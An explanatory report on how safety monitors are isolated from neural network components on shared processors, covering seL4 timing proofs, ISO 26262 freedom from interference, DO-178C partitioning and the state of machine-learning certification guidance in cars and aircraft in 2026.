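Budgets alone do not close such leaks. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes a method in which the kernel divides the shared cache between programs. When the kernel switches programs, it also clears the core's private cache and waits until a fixed time has passed, so that the length of the switch leaks no information. The programme of the seL4 Summit (2026) in September listed the proof of this method as ongoing.

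### Proved and measured bounds

Most of these timing figures come from measurements. The usual way to set an upper limit on delays in an operating system with memory protection is to run it under heavy load, take the longest delay measured and add a safety margin. The seL4 Foundation points out that this method does not guarantee a safe limit.

| Property | Evidence | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| seL4's code with budgets matches its specification | Proved in 2026 | 64-bit RISC-V |
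| Longest time in the seL4 kernel | Proved for an old version, not for the current one | 32-bit Arm |
| Delay caused by a runaway program with a budget | Measured | Intel Haswell, one core |
| Slowdown from other cores' memory traffic | Measured | Raspberry Pi 3, Intel UP, Jetson TX2 |
| Inference time of small neural controllers | Measured averages | Cortex-M33 |
| Memory delays caused by a GPU | Measured | GB10 |

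The proof in the first row is new. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) lists it as complete for 64-bit RISC-V and ongoing for 64-bit Arm, the architecture of many chips that run neural networks. The proof shows that the kernel follows its rules for budgets, but not that a particular monitor will meet its deadline. To show that, an engineer also needs the longest time that the monitor and the kernel can each take, and a proof that the whole schedule fits.

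seL4 does not respond to interrupts while it handles a request, except at certain points in long operations, so the monitor has to wait if the learned component makes a slow request just before the monitor should start. An engineer can shorten the wait by withholding the capabilities for slow operations from the learned component. Trustworthy Systems' *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4* gives destroying kernel objects as the slowest kind of operation. Lyons and colleagues also tied the precision of the budgets to the kernel's longest running time.

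seL4 once had proved limits for these times. The researchers had combined every possible path through the kernel with Arm's published figures for how long each instruction can take. Arm then stopped publishing the figures for a time, the analysis tool lost its maintainers, and the kernel changed. Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *Resurrecting seL4’s WCET Analysis*, write that seL4 consequently "lost any hard real-time guarantees".

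The researchers have now adapted another tool to analyse the whole kernel on 64-bit RISC-V. The analysis takes about three hours and so far gives 21 million cycles for the slowest request. At 1 GHz that is 21 milliseconds, longer than the period of Heiser's control loop. But the researchers consider the number almost meaningless because they used invented instruction times, assumed that every loop repeats 10 times, and did not exclude impossible paths. They expect to have proved instruction times for the CVA6, an open-source processor, in early 2027, and Heiser expects the method for checking whole schedules in September 2027.

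Even then, the limits will have to account for shared memory. The current analysis assumes 100 cycles for each access that misses both caches. If an accelerator or another core keeps the memory busy, such an access could take longer, and a proof based on a fixed figure would no longer guarantee that the monitor runs on time.

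## What road-vehicle and aviation rules require of software that shares a processor

A manufacturer of cars or aircraft must convince an assessor or a regulator that its safety monitor will work. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, and DO-178C, the main software standard for aircraft, both allow two approaches when the monitor shares a processor with a neural network. The manufacturer can develop all the software on that processor as rigorously as the monitor, or show that the other software cannot disable the monitor. Newer documents cover how to gain confidence in the network's outputs, and most of them were still drafts in December 2026.

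### The highest level, or freedom from interference

ISO 26262, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily the driver could prevent it. Engineers label software "QM", for quality managed, instead of assigning it an ASIL when ordinary quality control is enough.

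When components with different safety levels run together, the developer must develop all of them to the highest level present, unless the components meet the criteria for coexistence in Part 9 of the standard (ISO, 2018). The main criterion is freedom from interference, which means a failure in one component cannot spread to another and violate a safety requirement.

Developing a neural network to ASIL D is hardly practical. At that level, the standard highly recommends tests that show the separate effect of every condition in every decision in the code. A small network like PX4's has few decisions in its code, so a few inputs might exercise all of it, but the network's behaviour depends on 3,236 trained numbers that such tests barely examine. Developers therefore usually try to show freedom from interference instead.

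The 2018 edition still applies, since ISO reviewed and confirmed its software part in 2024. ISO is preparing a third edition. It opened the vote on the draft hardware part on 14 October 2026, and a draft of the software part also exists.

### Evidence for a van with a radar monitor

An annex to the software part of ISO 26262 groups interference into three kinds: timing and execution, memory, and exchange of information. Suppose a delivery van has a neural network that finds obstacles in camera images and requests a speed. A safety monitor on the same processor reads a radar and brakes if an obstacle comes within 25 metres. The carmaker has assigned ASIL D to the monitor and no ASIL to the network.

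| Kind of interference | What could go wrong in the van | Evidence the developer could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Timing and execution | The inference runtime loops forever or holds a lock that the monitor needs | Longest running times, an analysis of the schedule, tests with a runaway network |
| Memory | The runtime writes past its tensor arena and changes the 25-metre limit | The memory map, the protection settings, tests in which the network's task attempts forbidden accesses |
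| Exchange of information | A speed request arrives late, twice, out of order or damaged | Sequence numbers, checksums, age limits, tests that lose and alter messages |

The timing evidence needs a deadline, which comes from the van's movement. If it drives at 15 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 6 metres per second squared:

- Braking distance: 15² ÷ (2 × 6) = 18.75 m.
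- Distance to spare: 25 − 18.75 = 6.25 m.
- Time to cover the spare distance: 6.25 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.42 s.
- Time left for the software, if the brakes take 0.2 s to respond: about 0.22 s.

The developer then has to show that the radar reading, the monitor's calculation and the brake command together never take longer than 0.22 seconds, whatever the network does. A test with a runaway network measures the delay but does not guarantee an upper limit.

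For memory, the developer has to test every way of writing to the monitor's data. A test in which the network's task tries to overwrite the monitor's 25-metre limit checks the processor's memory protection, but not whether an accelerator could reach the same address by direct memory access (DMA). The developer has to test that separately by giving the accelerator an address it should not be able to write to.

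In the exchange of information, a sequence number exposes a lost or repeated message and a checksum exposes a damaged one, but neither exposes a dangerous speed that the network computed and sent in an intact message. The monitor therefore has to check whether the speed is safe. It also needs radar data that the network's software has not handled, or a way to check that this software has not altered the data.

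All of this evidence concerns faults. Carmakers handle attackers under a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

### How the argument changes with the protection

If the network and the monitor both run in privileged mode on an ordinary chip, the argument that their memory is isolated fails, even with a memory protection unit (MPU). WITTENSTEIN high integrity systems' *Using an MPU to Enforce Spatial Separation* (2020) warns customers that an MPU does not separate software that runs under the same MPU settings or can modify them.

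Storing the limit twice and comparing the copies would catch many accidental changes. But at ASIL D the standard requires dedicated hardware, or something equivalent, to support separation between software partitions. Without that support, the inference runtime would have to meet ASIL D too. CHERI hardware might satisfy the requirement even if the runtime and the monitor ran at the same privilege level, because neither would have a capability for the other's memory.

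Running the network in unprivileged mode behind an MPU gives the developer a workable argument for memory isolation. The software that sets up the MPU and switches between tasks must then meet ASIL D, because a bug in it, like those in Tock and FreeRTOS, could expose the monitor. Every interrupt handler that runs in privileged mode must also meet ASIL D. If the camera's driver contains such a handler, the developer has to bring the handler up to ASIL D or move most of its work out of privileged mode.

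Everything inside one partition still counts as one piece of software for this purpose. An MPU would not protect a fail-safe from the function it guards if both ran in the same task, an arrangement Barr described in Toyota's throttle computer.

Some suppliers sell much of this separation ready-made. Newman's *Freedom From Interference, Built In* describes an operating system for New Eagle's vehicle controllers. One of these controllers supports up to five partitions, for QM and each ASIL. The operating system shuts down execution when it detects a forbidden access. A developer would need to know exactly what stops, because the van would lose its emergency braking at 15 metres per second if the monitor stopped along with the network. New Eagle leaves the application to validate data that crosses between partitions.

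When a carmaker uses a certified separation kernel, the kernel's vendor, rather than the carmaker, provides the documents and tests that show the kernel meets ASIL D. The carmaker still has to follow the kernel's safety manual, use a supported processor, and show that its own memory map and channels are correct. A proof like seL4's would be strong evidence about the kernel's code, but an assessor would also expect the development records the standard requires.

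The certificate also does not cover delays from shared memory, so the developer still has to measure or bound them on the van's own hardware.

### Shared causes of failure

Freedom from interference means that a failure in one component cannot spread to the other. ISO 26262 uses a stricter term, independence, when there is also no single cause, such as a failed power supply, that could disable both.

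The difference matters if the carmaker wants to use the monitor to justify the network's lack of a rating. The standard allows a developer to split an ASIL D requirement between two components, for example by assigning ASIL D to one and QM to the other. But each component must be able to meet the requirement, and the two must be independent. The van's radar and camera would need to have separate causes of failure, so a shared connector or snow covering both could undermine the argument for independence. WITTENSTEIN high integrity systems notes that shared clocks and power supplies may also need justifying, even when each core has its own memory.

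The carmaker can avoid the split by assigning the whole requirement to the monitor. The network then must not interfere with the monitor, but the monitor must handle every obstacle without help from the camera.

### Partitions and time slots in aircraft

DO-178C assigns software one of five levels by the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft: catastrophic (level A), hazardous (B), major (C), minor (D) or no effect on safety (E). Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A, 62 at level C and 26 at level D.

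Under aviation rules, software at different assurance levels can share a processor if the developer partitions it. A partition must not corrupt another's code, data or devices, and may use the processor only during its scheduled time. The software that enforces the partitions must meet at least the level of the most critical partition. Without partitioning, all the software must meet the highest level that any of it requires, as is also the case in road vehicles.

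ARINC 653, an avionics standard for the interface between applications and the operating system, specifies a way to meet these conditions. Each partition has its own memory and fixed time slots in a repeating timetable. In a 50-millisecond timetable, a learned component might run for the first 30 milliseconds and the monitor for the next 10. The operating system stops the learned component at 30 milliseconds even if it has not finished. Partitions exchange messages through ports that an engineer connects in advance, so the learned component cannot open a new channel to the motors.

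Fixed time slots are a weaker guarantee on a multicore chip, because a program on another core can slow the monitor's memory access during its slot. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore ask applicants, in matching guidance (AMC 20-193 and AC 20-193), to identify such interference and verify that their countermeasures work.

*Safely Utilizing AI for Avionics and Pilot Operations* (Jaenicke, 2025) presents Green Hills Software's separation kernel as a way to keep AI errors from affecting other critical functions. Merlin Labs has chosen this kernel for its automated pilot. Although the slides are sales material, they treat certifying the AI as a separate problem from preventing interference. For certification, they list assurance of the learning process, explainability, stress testing and runtime monitoring.

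### How a monitor can lower the network's level

DO-178C lets a developer assign a lower software level to a function if a safety monitor supervises it. The monitor must meet the level that matches the function's most severe failure, while the function needs only the level that matches the effect of losing it. The monitor must also keep working when the function fails and detect those failures reliably. Fenn and colleagues doubted that developers could show such reliable detection when the function is a learned component.

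If a neural network steers an aircraft on approach, a wrong command near the ground could be catastrophic, so the network would start at level A. If the monitor reliably catches such commands and switches to a conventional autopilot, the remaining effect might be a sudden increase in the crew's workload, which the manufacturer classes as major. The network would then fall to level C, which removes only 9 of the 71 objectives, though some of the remaining ones are also less demanding. It would fall to level E only if losing the network had no effect on safety.

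Even the lower level is awkward for a neural network, because DO-178C expects engineers to trace software behaviour to written requirements. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, note that DO-178C does not account for the network's dependence on data. They describe runtime assurance, under the standard practice ASTM F3269-21, as an alternative route for complex functions that developers cannot assure in advance. This route is essentially the Simplex architecture used as a certification strategy.

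### The documents on machine learning in December 2026

The main document on AI in cars is ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), published in December 2024. It covers risks from systematic errors, random hardware errors and "output insufficiencies" in a vehicle's AI. The last category matters most for the monitor debate because a network may misjudge a scene even when its software and memory work perfectly. An earlier ISO draft also included data quality and architectural measures for controlling failures, so the document treats protection around the network and evidence about it as parts of one safety argument.

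ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ranks below an international standard. ISO decided in February 2026 to revise it, and work on a full ISO 8800 series has begun. ISO registered the first part, on vocabulary, as a new project on 7 October 2026. According to ISO, a second part will set general requirements for AI safety. Neither part was finished as of December 2026.

In aviation, EASA's guidance has reached the stage of proposed rules. A September 2026 conference paper by EASA (2026) gives the dates:

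- **March 2024:** Issue 2 of its concept paper, with guidance for AI that assists people or works with them.
- **10 November 2025:** NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI.
- **3 June 2026:** Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation.

EASA stopped taking comments on Proposed Issue 03 on 12 August 2026, as it had announced. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had not yet answered the comments on NPA 2025-07, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation.

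SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, are jointly writing a standard for developing aircraft systems that use machine learning. It will be published as both ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

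Guidance on certifying neural flight controllers may take longer. Hegre and colleagues trained PX4's network by reinforcement learning, but NPA 2025-07 covers only supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning, due in June 2027. A manufacturer that wanted to certify a controller trained this way in 2026 would have had to agree with the authority on what evidence to provide.

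### Can a monitor stand in for assurance of the network?

Supporters of the monitor approach argue that developers don't need to understand a network if it cannot cause harm. LDRA, which sells testing tools, presents this argument in *How software segregation minimizes the impact of AI/ML on safety-critical software*, drawing on the researchers Braband and Schäbe. They treat the network as a black box and put a "guardian" after it, which developers can build and test by existing methods. If the guardian keeps the risk acceptable for any output, the network needs no rating of its own. The approach can also reduce the work of updating the network, because an engineer may be able to retrain it and keep the evidence for the monitor, as with Nesti and colleagues' pendulum.

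The argument is strongest when the monitor can measure the danger directly, as the Little Bird's geo-fence did, and weaker when the safe action depends on what the network detects. The van's monitor brakes when the radar finds an obstacle, but it has no rule against braking. If the network falsely detected an obstacle on a motorway and requested a full stop, the monitor would allow it, and a truck behind might hit the van. To prevent this, the carmaker would need to add a second rule that recognises unnecessary braking, or give the network its own safety requirement and ASIL.

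Torens and colleagues worked on a harder case, an air taxi that must not land on people. A network searches the camera image for people, and the air taxi lands only if the network finds none. A monitor cannot easily confirm that nobody is there without another reliable person detector. Their monitor therefore checks whether the network is working in the conditions they designed it for, such as an altitude of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of up to 10 metres per second and a camera angle within 10 degrees of straight down. It also compares image properties such as brightness with those of the training images.

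Researchers tested the system on a drone, with puppets as the people on the ground, and concluded that such monitoring can support safety. The monitor can reject an image that is too dark, but if the network misses a person in a bright image taken from 30 metres, every check passes. The developer still needs evidence from the network's data, training and tests that such misses are rare.

EASA demands this evidence because the main challenge is to guarantee that a network trained on samples performs well enough on new data (quoted in Aviation Today, 2021). EASA calls the process learning assurance. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA asks for representative data, robustness tests, in-service performance monitoring, human oversight and a link to the aircraft's safety assessment.

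A calculation shows how much of this burden a monitor can remove. Aviation authorities generally want a catastrophic failure of a large airliner's system to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Suppose a monitor misses 1 in 1,000 harmful outputs, and every missed one is catastrophic:

- Acceptable rate of harmful outputs: 10⁻⁹ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one in a million hours.
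- Failure-free test hours needed to support that rate with 95% confidence: about 3 million.
- Hours needed without the monitor: about 3 billion.

The monitor reduces the required flight testing by a factor of a thousand, but 3 million hours is still about 340 years of continuous flight. If the monitor missed 1 in 10 harmful outputs instead, the network would need 300 million hours. The figures also assume that test flights resemble real ones, and that the monitor misses harmful outputs no more often in situations that confuse the network than in others. The second assumption could easily fail if the monitor and the network share a sensor.

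How much assurance a monitor can replace depends on the hazard. A network steering an aircraft may need little evidence that it will stay inside a permitted area if a well-tested geo-fence enforces the boundary, but a network that decides whether a landing site is clear needs a great deal of evidence. This fits EASA's principle that assurance effort should match both the risk and the reliance on the AI. EASA's 2024 concept paper has a chapter on AI safety risk mitigation, an extra layer of protection for cases where learning assurance and explainability leave too much risk.

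Some researchers think the existing rules could allow less demanding uses of machine learning. Torens and colleagues cite work that combines protective architecture with adapted DO-178C objectives to reach level C. They also cite a more recent argument that the current framework should be enough for most low-risk applications. A network that suggests emergency landing sites to a pilot might qualify if the pilot has the time and information to reject a bad suggestion.
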